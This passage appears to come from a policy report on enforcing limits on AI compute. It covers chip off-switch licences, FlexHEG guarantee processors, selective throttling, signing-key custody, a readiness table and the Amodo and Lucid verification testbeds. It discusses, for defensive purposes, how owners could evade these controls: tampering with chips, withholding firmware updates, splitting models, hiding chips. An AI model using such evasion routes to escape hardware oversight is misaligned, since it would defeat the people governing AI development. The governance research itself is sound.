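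The cost also makes a company less likely to act on its own. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA TODAY that shutting off a data centre exposes its owner to legal claims and angry customers, because everything running there stops. If the owner isn't liable for the harm caused by leaving the machines on, it may have no rational reason to turn them off. He also doubts that government staff could decide as quickly and confidently as the people who operate the model. A regulator could reduce the delay by agreeing the conditions for a shutdown with each operator in advance.

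### One site and a worldwide halt

Vermeer said that stopping AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", perhaps just pulling a plug. That is fair if whoever pulls it also controls the backup power. But other models would keep running, and other companies would keep operating.

Taking one company's language model offline may not stop an AI agent, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY. The program that directs the agent is separate from the model, may be only 20 to 30 lines long, and can switch to another company's model. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stopped.

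His argument is much weaker for a large training run, which can't move to another company's service in the same way. Such a run needs thousands of chips that can work together, and it stops if enough of them lose power. Restarting it elsewhere would require another large set of chips and a copy of the checkpoint.

To halt training worldwide, governments would first have to find the chips, most of which Epoch AI hadn't matched to identified facilities. Every country with a large site would then have to order its own sites to shut down and let outsiders confirm that they had. A country that refused could keep training while its rivals' machines were off.

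The electricity system also limits the speed of a halt. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would draw about 30 gigawatts. PJM alone serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites, though not all of them run AI. If PJM lost that whole load at once, the drop would be more than two and a half times the size of the July 2026 event. Grid operators would need to reduce the load in stages, so rival governments would have to agree on a schedule that kept their shutdowns roughly equal at every stage.

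## Off-switches built into AI chips

A chip off-switch is circuitry that stops a chip working unless the chip holds a valid authorisation. It would still take effect if someone moved the chip to a secret building with its own generators, whereas inspectors can lock a breaker only at a site they know about and can enter. Ansari rates such switches as technically plausible but finds no working prototype. The published designs differ in how they would resist tampering and in whether they would stop a chip completely.

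### Licences that run out

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a remote off-switch is reliable only if the chip needs repeated permission to keep running and stops when that permission runs out. A switch that waited for a "stop" command would be easy to defeat, because the owner controls which signals reach the chip.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a licence scheme with five steps:

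1. The chip generates a new random number, and its owner passes the number to an authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key. The result is a licence.
3. The chip uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and belongs to the number it has just generated.
4. The chip adds a fixed amount to its *usage allowance*.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the chip stops when it reaches zero.

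The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. It is 128 bits long, so even after tens of trillions of licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about $10^{-25}$. Since every licence adds to the allowance, the authority must also limit how many licences it issues, or an owner could build up a reserve.

A licence for seven days of work lets a chip run for up to seven more days after the authority refuses to renew it. (An owner who ran the chip at half speed could spread the work over 14 days but wouldn't get any more of it.) For a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the remaining work could be considerable:

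| Work covered by each licence | Most compute possible after a refusal | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 8,760 |
| 1 day | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 365 |
| 7 days | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 52 |
| 30 days | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 12 |

A seven-day licence would therefore let this cluster complete a run above the EU threshold after the refusal. Each licence would have to cover less than seven hours to keep the run below the $10^{24}$ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. But with such short licences, a brief fault at the authority could stop every honest operator's chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or send the licences by satellite or on a storage device.

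In his design, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Inspectors who can reach a site could cancel the rest of a long licence by briefly cutting the power, and the chips couldn't restart without a new one. This would be a nuisance in ordinary operation, because operators would need new licences after every power failure or repair.

### Petrie's thousands of security blocks

Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, throughout the chip, so that an attacker can't get around the off-switch by defeating just one. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance counter, and needs its own licence.

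Each block also does a small but essential part of the chip's normal work. It might add numbers, or send a packet of data left or right depending on the first digit of the packet's address. A block without an allowance stops doing this job, and the chip's calculations fail. Cutting the blocks out would therefore break the chip.

The only key in a block is the authority's public key, which the manufacturer wires permanently into the circuit. An attacker who read it would gain nothing, because a public key can check licences but not produce them. Location checks and attestation, by contrast, depend on a secret key inside the chip.

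The signature checker is the largest part of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. With 10,000 blocks, this gives the half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors mentioned earlier:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.005 = 0.5\%$$

The blocks would take up little space but could be hard to add. Engineers would have to fit them among circuits that depend on precise timing, and a faulty block could stop a chip that had a valid licence.

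A simple calculation shows why many blocks are harder to defeat than one. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of disabling all of them is

$$0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 37\% \quad \text{or} \quad 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.005\%$$

With 10,000 blocks, the attacker would succeed on about one chip in 22,000.

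The calculation is much too optimistic if one method can defeat every block at once. A flaw in the signature scheme would do so, and so might a disturbance to the power supply that made all the blocks skip a check. Petrie's answer to the second problem is to have the blocks make their checks at random times. For the first, he would mix several kinds of block in each chip:

- Some would use a permanent counter instead of a random number generator. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 one-time memory cells per block.
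- Some would share a secret key with the authority, in case a quantum computer breaks the public-key method.
- Some would use no cryptography. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits, and a monthly licence would have to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences an eavesdropper would know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a new licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

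An attacker might also edit the circuits physically. Petrie expects this to be very difficult on a large scale, because modern AI chips have features too small for the most common editing tools to resolve. He would also place the security circuits next to the ones they control, so that an editing mistake would damage the chip. Auditors would have to check the layout for any route that let data bypass the security circuits.

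Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret private project, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government is a more ambitious goal, since a government may have unknown tools or influence over the factory. The design exists only on paper, and Petrie reports no simulation or test chip. His security argument is well reasoned, but nobody has tested it by attacking a real chip.

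### A working gate on a smaller chip

The closest working hardware protects a much smaller machine. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate for a chip that combines an ordinary processor with reprogrammable circuits. Some of those circuits formed an *accelerator* that did the matrix multiplications for a language model. Normally, software on the processor can start any job on the accelerator. In El-Hadedy's design, a separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job before any of it reaches the accelerator, and accepts it only if its number is higher than the last.

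In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. This is good evidence that a small circuit can block unapproved work with little delay, even when hostile software controls the processor.

El-Hadedy's work doesn't show that an off-switch would stop a dishonest owner. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes that someone trustworthy controls the gate's key, reset and configuration. But in a compute agreement, the suspected party would usually have the chips in its own building. The gate is also a single barrier on a small device, and nobody has shown that the method works across thousands of data-centre chips.

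### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

Petrie's security blocks count operations but don't identify their purpose. If a lawful chatbot and a forbidden training run shared chips, refusing a licence would stop both. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is designed to be more selective. It builds on the enclosed meter described earlier, with a separate *guarantee processor* sealed in beside the AI chip. If sensors detected a break-in, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

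The guarantee processor could simply produce signed reports about the chip's work, or it could enforce rules. For example, it could:

- block any operation that would take a training run over a compute limit;
- require a licence for large training runs but not for other work;
- stop the chip if its owner doesn't install a required update, perhaps every three months.

A chip whose licence had expired could fall back on a *baseline ruleset*, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. These rules might always allow work on small clusters, or inference with approved models. The authority could then stop a training run without interrupting those uses. But it would be hard to make owners update the baseline rules, so a loophole in them might be permanent. A model that seemed safe when the authority approved it might also turn out to be dangerous.

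Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss the option of placing the guarantee processor on the chip's main data path, where it would encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. The processor could then identify which chips were working together, because only chips with the right key could read the data. For an H100, they estimate that encrypting the traffic on its fastest links to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, and encrypting its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. Special circuits could do this work, so the chip might not slow down by that much.

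The enclosure may be the harder part. It has to let out as much as 1.2 kilowatts of heat from each chip without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. For security, technicians should never open it, so a part that fails inside has to stay there. An enclosure around a whole server or rack would be quicker to develop than one around each chip, but an attacker who broke into it would reach many chips at once.

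IBM and a company called Private Machines sell small security processors in enclosures with the highest US certification. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne think a government probably could. If the processor is only used to report on past work, the enclosure may only need to show that someone has tampered with it. To enforce a limit on future work, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before an attacker can remove the guarantee processor.

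Even a perfect enclosure would leave some ways around the limits. A developer could divide a large system into several models that each stay under a limit. If a model's parameters can leave the protected chips, someone else could train the model further on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues think cautious thresholds would largely deal with further training, but that a system made of separate modules would be harder to detect.

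Engineers have built a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. The complete system, which uses a guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure to enforce training rules, exists only as a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

### Slowing chips selectively

A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from RAND in which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a 29-day training run would take almost eight years.

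In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) looked for ways to slow language models without making the chip useless for other work. They concentrated on memory because AI chips need a constant supply of data. Two kinds of memory inside the chip mattered most: the *L2 cache*, which holds recently used data for the whole chip, and *shared memory*, a smaller, faster store inside each processing core.

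The researchers used a detailed software simulator of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. They ran the matrix multiplications that take up most of the time in inference and restricted one resource at a time, usually to an eighth of its normal level. They treated prefill (reading the user's input) and decode (producing the answer) separately. Four controls stood out:

| Control | Slower prefill | Slower decode | Extra one-bit storage circuits |
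|---|---|---|---|
| Use less of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay each request to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Limit how often the L2 cache replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Limit access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None |

The percentages show the loss of speed. Prefill reuses a lot of data, so a smaller cache forces the chip to fetch that data again from its main memory. Decode reuses little data but often has to wait for it, so longer delays have more effect. A regulator would need at least one control for each phase to slow all of inference.

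The controls would use very little of the chip. Most are variations on circuits that processors already have, which should make them easier to design and test. In the simulation, prefill settled at its new speed within about 5,000 to 7,000 clock cycles for the two limits on access and 80,000 for the smaller cache. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units.)

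Ma and Forzani also tested six programs that don't use language models, including scientific and graphics software. The L2 controls slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language-model work. Limiting shared memory had the same effect, except on one physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

These results are promising for limiting what a running model can do, but they are weaker evidence that the controls could stop training. The researchers didn't simulate training or build a chip. Like prefill, large training runs consist mainly of big matrix multiplications, so the controls that slow prefill might also slow training, but this would need testing. Even an 80% cut in speed would only lengthen a 29-day run to 145 days.

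The controls also need a trigger, which the researchers leave open. They assume that an attacker can't alter the chip's circuits. An authority could send a signed command, but the chip's owner could block it. Combining the controls with a licence would avoid this problem, because the chip would slow down automatically when the licence ran out.

### The timetable, and chips already sold

Off-switches would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, according to the same estimate that Ansari cites for on-chip meters. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have them sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

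Petrie and Aarne give a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The second period would be longer if the AI boom slowed and companies bought new chips less quickly. The estimate also starts from when chip makers begin work, and Nvidia opposes the idea.

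*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that regulators don't need to control every chip because, as with a chip registry, the uncontrolled share would shrink over time. Growth figures partly support this. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide only about 4% of the total after four years.

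But the old chips would still exist. The 20.2 million leading chips that Epoch has counted could fill about 200 clusters of 100,000 chips each. At the same growth rate, every ten months of delay in introducing off-switches would double the computing power without them. The falling share is reassuring if the aim is to control the most advanced training, which needs huge numbers of the newest chips, but much less so for a low, fixed cap like MIRI's, which a modest number of old chips could exceed.

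Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne discuss several weaker measures for chips already sold:

- **New firmware.** The manufacturer could issue firmware that requires regular licences. Many AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which makes it hard to replace, though not for someone able to attack the chip physically. Owners would also have to install the update.
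- **New parts.** A server's network card or management module could give way to one that contains a guarantee processor. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but an attacker could separate the part from the chip more easily.
- **Seals, cameras or a retrofitted enclosure.** Seals and cameras can reveal tampering but can't stop a chip.
- **Software that records the chip's work.** This can help to confirm what a chip has done, but the owner can run different software instead.

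A licence requirement added through a firmware update is the closest that existing chips could come to having an off-switch. Ansari notes that it would resemble Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks processor features after the customer pays. A regulator could make the update a condition of support or further sales, but a government hoarding chips for a secret project would have little reason to accept it.

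Barnett would therefore reserve built-in controls for the next generation of chips, which could be built to work only if they securely confirmed their location. For existing chips, governments would still depend on tracking and, at known sites, locked breakers.

### Nvidia and China object

In July 2025, China questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip, partly over off-switches. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The quoted statement named no experts and gave no technical evidence.

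Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in early August. He had previously worked on cybersecurity for the US government, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar depend on the company's GPUs.

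Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published its reply in English and Chinese, and also used it to urge American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips. Nvidia called such features permanent flaws and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Part of this objection applies less to licences than to a remote stop command. A hacker couldn't turn off a licensed chip by sending it a message, because the chip has no stop command. A law could also limit the requirement to data-centre AI chips, which would exempt most scanners and radar systems. And a published licence system isn't a back door in the usual sense, since buyers would know about it.

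The rest of the objection is harder to answer. A hacker who disabled the licensing authority for long enough would stop every chip that depended on it. A mistake in the circuits would be permanent, because nobody can patch a finished chip the way they patch software. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might avoid a chip that another country could turn off, but that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

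Being open about the off-switch wouldn't satisfy China either if the United States issued the licences, because the United States would then officially hold the power that the regulator had accused Nvidia of hiding. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, since many states would refuse to give one authority so much power over them.

### Who would hold the signing keys

Anyone who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences, making the off-switch useless. Changing the key wouldn't help with chips already sold, because the old public key is part of their circuits. If every copy of the private key were lost or destroyed, the chips would stop when their licences ran out and could never start again.

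Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backup copies in several places and using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock every chip. He would also keep the keys in *hardware security modules*, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. With 10,000 blocks in each chip and weekly licences, a site with 100,000 chips would need a billion signatures a week, or about 1,700 a second, so the keys couldn't stay locked in a vault.

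His main protection is to divide the signing power, so that several independent parties have to cooperate to issue a licence. The number required affects both theft and abuse. With five key-holders:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief would need | Holders who could stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | All 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | Any 1 |

Requiring three of five signatures seems a sensible compromise for a group of countries, but two countries alone have no middle option. If the United States and China both had to sign, each could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If either signature were enough, each could license its own chips without the other's consent. An agreement between the two would probably need other countries that both trust to hold keys as well. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

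To address the fear of hidden control, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processors, so that outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen ones. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree. These measures would make a back door much harder to hide, but scans might miss sabotage that adds no circuits, such as the altered silicon in the experiment Cankaya cites.

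The second is to let chips work offline between renewals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes periodic reauthorisation, with inspections where necessary, so that a chip wouldn't need a constant connection to a foreign authority. The owner would still have to send out the random numbers, which would amount to 16 gigabytes at each renewal for the same site with 100,000 chips. Since random numbers look much like encrypted data, the owner might worry that some of them concealed its secrets. Petrie acknowledges this problem, especially for data centres that operators have deliberately cut off from the internet.

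Petrie and colleagues accept that a country that makes its own advanced chips could also leave an agreement gradually, by producing chips without the controls. Monitoring chip factories would therefore matter as much as protecting the keys.

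## Which mechanisms are deployed, which are prototypes and which are designs

Off-switches in AI chips exist only as designs, while satellite images and electricity meters are already used daily for other purposes. The table gives each mechanism's readiness, the largest scale at which anyone has demonstrated it, who runs it, and whether outsiders have publicly tried to defeat it.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Largest scale shown | Who operates it | Independent attack |
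|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports of training compute | Deployed for governance | EU-wide | Developers | None known |
| Cloud billing records | Deployed for another purpose | Major cloud companies | Cloud companies | None known |
| Satellite images | Deployed for another purpose | Sites with 46% of AI computing capacity | Epoch AI, commercial analysts | None known |
| Electricity records | Deployed for another purpose | Whole grids | Electricity companies | None known |
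| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Deployed for another purpose | Over 100,000 chips | Data centres and Nvidia | None known |
| Location checks by signal delay | Design | No confirmed trial | Nobody confirmed | None known |
| Chip registry | Design | None | Nobody | None known |
| On-site inspection | Deployed for another purpose | Nuclear sites worldwide | International Atomic Energy Agency | None known at AI sites |
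| Whistleblower rewards | Deployed for another purpose | Over $2 billion paid | US securities regulator | Not applicable |
| Workload classification from chip readings | Prototype | 8 chips | Researchers | None known |
| Current probe on a chip | Prototype | 1 chip | Researchers | None known, but a re-test elsewhere found errors |
| Power meter that detects training at a whole site | Prototype | Simulated site | Researchers | None known |
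| FLOP meter inside the chip | Design | None | Nobody | None known |
| Attestation | Deployed for another purpose | 72-chip rack, according to Nvidia | Cloud companies | Yes, successful |
| Re-running inference | Prototype | Models of up to 30 billion parameters | Researchers | None known |
| Checking training logs | Prototype | Small models such as GPT-2 | Researchers | Yes, successful against an earlier version |
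| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototype | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | Researchers | None known |
| Network-tap gateway | Design | 39 megabits a second, in simulation | Nobody | None known |
| Memory wipes | Design | First experiments | Amodo | None known |
| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | Design | None | Nobody | None known |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Deployed for another purpose | OpenAI's research inference | OpenAI | None known |
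| Government order against a model | Deployed for another purpose | Two models | US Commerce Department | Not applicable |
| Cutting a site's power | Deployed for another purpose | Rooms and whole sites | Data centres | None known |
| Reducing power on request | Prototype | 25% cut on 256 chips | Emerald AI | None known |
| Chip off-switch | Design | None | Nobody | None known |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Design | One component | Researchers | None known |
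| Slowing chips selectively | Design | Simulated A100 | Researchers | None known |

The only entry deployed for governance is the developers' own reporting, which has no technical check behind it. Outsiders have published successful attacks on attestation and on an early method of checking training logs. Most of the other mechanisms have no published breaks because nobody has published an attempt, though companies and intelligence agencies may have run tests that they haven't disclosed.

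### Ansari's taxonomy

Ansari reviewed work on compute governance from 2022 to 2026, together with engineering research on hardware security and chip supply chains. He merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. His ratings adapt *technology readiness levels* (TRL), a nine-step scale engineers use to describe how close an invention is to routine use. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating.

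| Ansari's rating | TRL | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud records, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registry, location tracking by software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip FLOP meters, proof-of-training, off-switches |
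| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only after several parties sign |

A mechanism that Ansari rates "currently deployable" is therefore not necessarily in use. For power monitoring, he gives this top rating only to coarse detection of large electricity use, and he rates identifying AI work one class lower. He also rates on-site inspection as deployable, but cites an auditing framework that describes its own most demanding level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception.

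His ratings estimate how much work remains, while the four levels in the first table describe what exists today. A chip registry needs no scientific breakthrough, but nobody has built one, so it is "near-term" on his scale and only a design on the table's.

Ansari then assesses how well each mechanism suits four settings: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty, and voluntary action by companies. A national regulator can do much of its work with cloud records, customer checks and reporting rules. On-chip meters, proof-of-training and hardware off-switches would matter more for a treaty, but all three still require research, so he concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature.

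The finding is accurate for checks on what chips compute and for controls built into them, but less so for treaty verification as a whole, because Ansari also gives high treaty ratings to on-site inspection and power monitoring, which resemble what nuclear inspectors do. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven call for on-site inspectors and seven for a registry of chip locations. Four call for verification mechanisms on the chip, four for kill switches and three for re-running declared work.

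Readiness is also a poor guide to how well a method works at a given scale. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, stopping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden ones. They argue that as a compute threshold falls, the search for hidden chips fails first, even though it uses some of the most established methods. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The proposals nevertheless focus mostly on sites already under monitoring.

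Chip controls might also come too late, even if work on them starts promptly. Governments could most easily require them while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. That leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in his optimistic one. By the estimate cited earlier, the controls wouldn't be widespread before mid-2032.

Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work, without consulting a panel of experts, and didn't assess what the mechanisms would cost. His list also omits two of the more practical ways to stop a model: halting jobs with software and cutting the electricity to a site.

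### Amodo's status review and pilot

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, publishes a review of the field called the *Verification SitRep*. It tracks the technology needed to identify what chips are doing by re-running their work. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports these grades:

| Item | Amodo's assessment |
|---|---|
| Basic algorithms | Significant progress |
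| Security of the servers that re-run work | Not on track |
| Reporting of verification results | Not on track |
| Assurance that network taps are correctly installed | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
| Attack tests of recomputation | Not started |

The algorithms are much more developed than the work on protecting the machines involved and proving that a tap captures all the traffic it should. A verifier needs both the protection and the proof before it can rely on the algorithms.

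According to its announcement, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the re-running method that tolerates rounding noise, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Separate teams are working on hashing network packets, analysing power use, designing taps and wiping memory. The announcement gives no detection rates, error rates or traffic speeds for the pilot.

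The laboratory experiments described earlier therefore remain the main evidence for DiFR. Testing it on a rack with taps could show whether the method still works on records captured from live cables, where missing packets or incomplete logs could also cause mismatches. That would test only inference on one rack, so success wouldn't show that the system could check a large training run.

Amodo says such tools might check, for example, that chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular model that has passed agreed safety tests, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data. It asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, since some tools can check several claims and others only one.

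Proving which model is running may be the easiest place to start. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, calls this commercially useful and technically tractable. An auditor could confirm that customers are using the version it tested, and a developer could detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of parameters. But the report says many of the approaches discussed at the meeting aren't ready to deploy at scale. Confidential computing, for instance, is generally impractical for large training runs and for running models whose parameters fill several terabytes.

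### Lucid's European testbed

Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up a testbed at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute runs clusters for domestic users and has agreed to put monitoring equipment on machines doing real work. The first version covers two H100 servers with eight chips each, and Lucid wants to check three claims:

- **Where the chips are.** A small module in each server starts before the main processor, checks the firmware and gives the server an identity that inspectors can compare with its physical location.
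- **How they are being used.** The operator signs a list of jobs, and a monitoring computer compares it with power readings and records from the network.
- **Which model is loaded.** The CPUs and GPUs attest to their software and the model.

The monitoring computer then issues a signed receipt linked to the previous one, which makes it hard to alter or remove an old receipt. It never copies or keeps the full network traffic, so the operator's data stays private, but nobody can later re-run work from a complete record of that traffic. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately.

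The most valuable feature is that Lucid builds and repairs the system while the host institute designs and controls the attacks. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and the two must agree on rules for publishing the results, including failures, before testing starts. The attacks will include false attestation, forged power readings, hidden communication and physical tampering. This would address the shortage of independent attacks shown in the first table.

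Lucid has set four targets for the 18-month project. The system should estimate compute from power use with at most 10% error against H100 benchmarks, detect when the chips are moved without authorisation, and detect network traffic above an approved limit. Lucid also has to fix every security flaw rated high or critical in testing.

The 10% target needs careful reading. An estimate can be accurate for known benchmark jobs and still fail when an operator changes the work to mislead it, as the research on power meters showed. The same percentage error also matters much more at a large site:

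| Site, at 40% utilisation | Compute in a year | 10% of that |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| 100,000 H100s | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |

The error is far below any legal threshold on 16 chips, but on 100,000 chips it is about 13 times the EU threshold, enough to conceal a large training run. An estimator that met the target could still reveal gross misreporting, but the verifier would need re-runs or other evidence to detect anything smaller.

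Neither company has announced results from the testbed. Amodo describes Lucid as already operating it, while Lucid describes starting the project. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that the equipment can't check undeclared chips, and that the tests can measure and limit hidden channels but not remove them all. It says the system is not strong enough for a treaty.

Amodo and Lucid both build verification equipment and would benefit if governments or companies paid for more of it. Amodo presents Lucid's testbed as evidence of progress, and Lucid cites Amodo's grades to explain why its testbed is needed. The grades may still be right, and they don't flatter the field, since most items are marked "not on track". But outside experts should repeat the assessment, and the published attack results will be better evidence than either firm's description.

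Lucid also offers researchers free access to a separate test space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish what they find. Lucid's *Lab Access Program* describes a single cabinet with no guaranteed AI chips and no high-speed training network. Researchers could use the cabinet to practise inspections or install sensors, but not to measure how a large training run looks from outside.

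### From 16 chips to 100,000

A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers, or 6,250 times as many as Lucid's testbed. How much equipment a verifier would have to install depends on where it goes:

| Position of the equipment | Units for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| In every server, as in Lucid's design | 12,500 |
| Around groups of 300 chips | About 330 |
| At the site's outside connections, with one unit per 5,000 chips | 20 |

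The second row follows Cankaya's proposal for taps around groups of a few hundred chips. The third follows *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which suggests that a large site might divide its gateway into several units that each serve thousands of chips. Fewer units are easier to install and guard, but equipment at the outside connections can't monitor traffic between servers.

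The verifier also has to check that no cable bypasses the equipment. With two servers, an inspector can trace every cable by hand. In a large data centre, this would take a team with accurate plans, and somebody would have to check again after every change to the network. Lucid expects the hardest parts of scaling up to be the number of devices and making sure that they are properly installed.

A small test can't measure rare errors either. If both of Lucid's servers ran for the full 18 months without a false alarm, that would give three server-years of evidence. The true rate could still be as high as one false alarm per server per year, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 12,500 servers would produce 34 false alarms a day. Only a longer or larger trial could rule this out.

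Maintenance would add to the inspectors' workload. At the per-chip rate of interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3 405B, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 47 times a day, and inspectors would have to check any repair that broke a seal. The monitoring devices will also fail, so the agreement would have to specify whether a server may keep running while its monitor is broken. Stopping the server costs the operator money, but letting it run leaves a gap in the monitoring.

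The checking devices are attractive targets for attack. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls network taps a critical point of failure for both parties. If thousands of identical devices were installed, a single design flaw would affect them all.

How secure the devices must be depends on the opponent. Ansari distinguishes three:

- Companies trying to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly attack the software. Signed firmware and secure start-up can stop much of this.
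- Well-funded groups outside government could also measure or disturb a device's power supply to extract secrets or make it skip a check.
- Governments could cut into chips and edit their circuits. Doing this to thousands of devices would be uneconomic, so sabotage at the factory is the greater danger.

He argues that the equipment should cost companies and private groups more to defeat than compliance would, and that an attack by a government should leave traces inspectors can find. This standard is easier to meet than making the equipment impossible to break, but it works only if inspectors regularly examine the devices. It also suits monitoring better than shutdown, since inspectors may not find evidence of tampering until after a forbidden run has finished.

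The estimated costs look manageable. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. Cankaya would ideally limit monitoring to 1% of that, which is $30 million or $2,400 per server, and sets an upper limit of 10%, or $24,000 per server. The gateway's designers expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration device in a few months from comparatively cheap parts. Location checks could be cheaper still, as Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmark servers. None of these figures includes the inspectors, guards and repairs that a hostile setting would require, so the full cost remains unknown.

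Funding can't settle whether a rival government would trust the equipment. Lucid's host volunteered for the test, whereas such a government would be protecting military and commercial secrets. It would want its own specialists to attack the equipment, inspect the factory and take apart devices they chose at random. A successful test in Europe could give the United States and China a common design to examine, but each would have to repeat much of the work before relying on it.

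### Who pays for the work

Much of the support described in *AViD Workshop 2026* is for individual researchers and new teams. The organisers offered quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, offered $10,000 for each successful proposal, plus help finding a team and further funding. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. Government money also comes through the institute that hosts Lucid's testbed.

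These programmes can produce prototypes, but a system for rival states would cost tens of millions of dollars even by the most optimistic estimate that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected.

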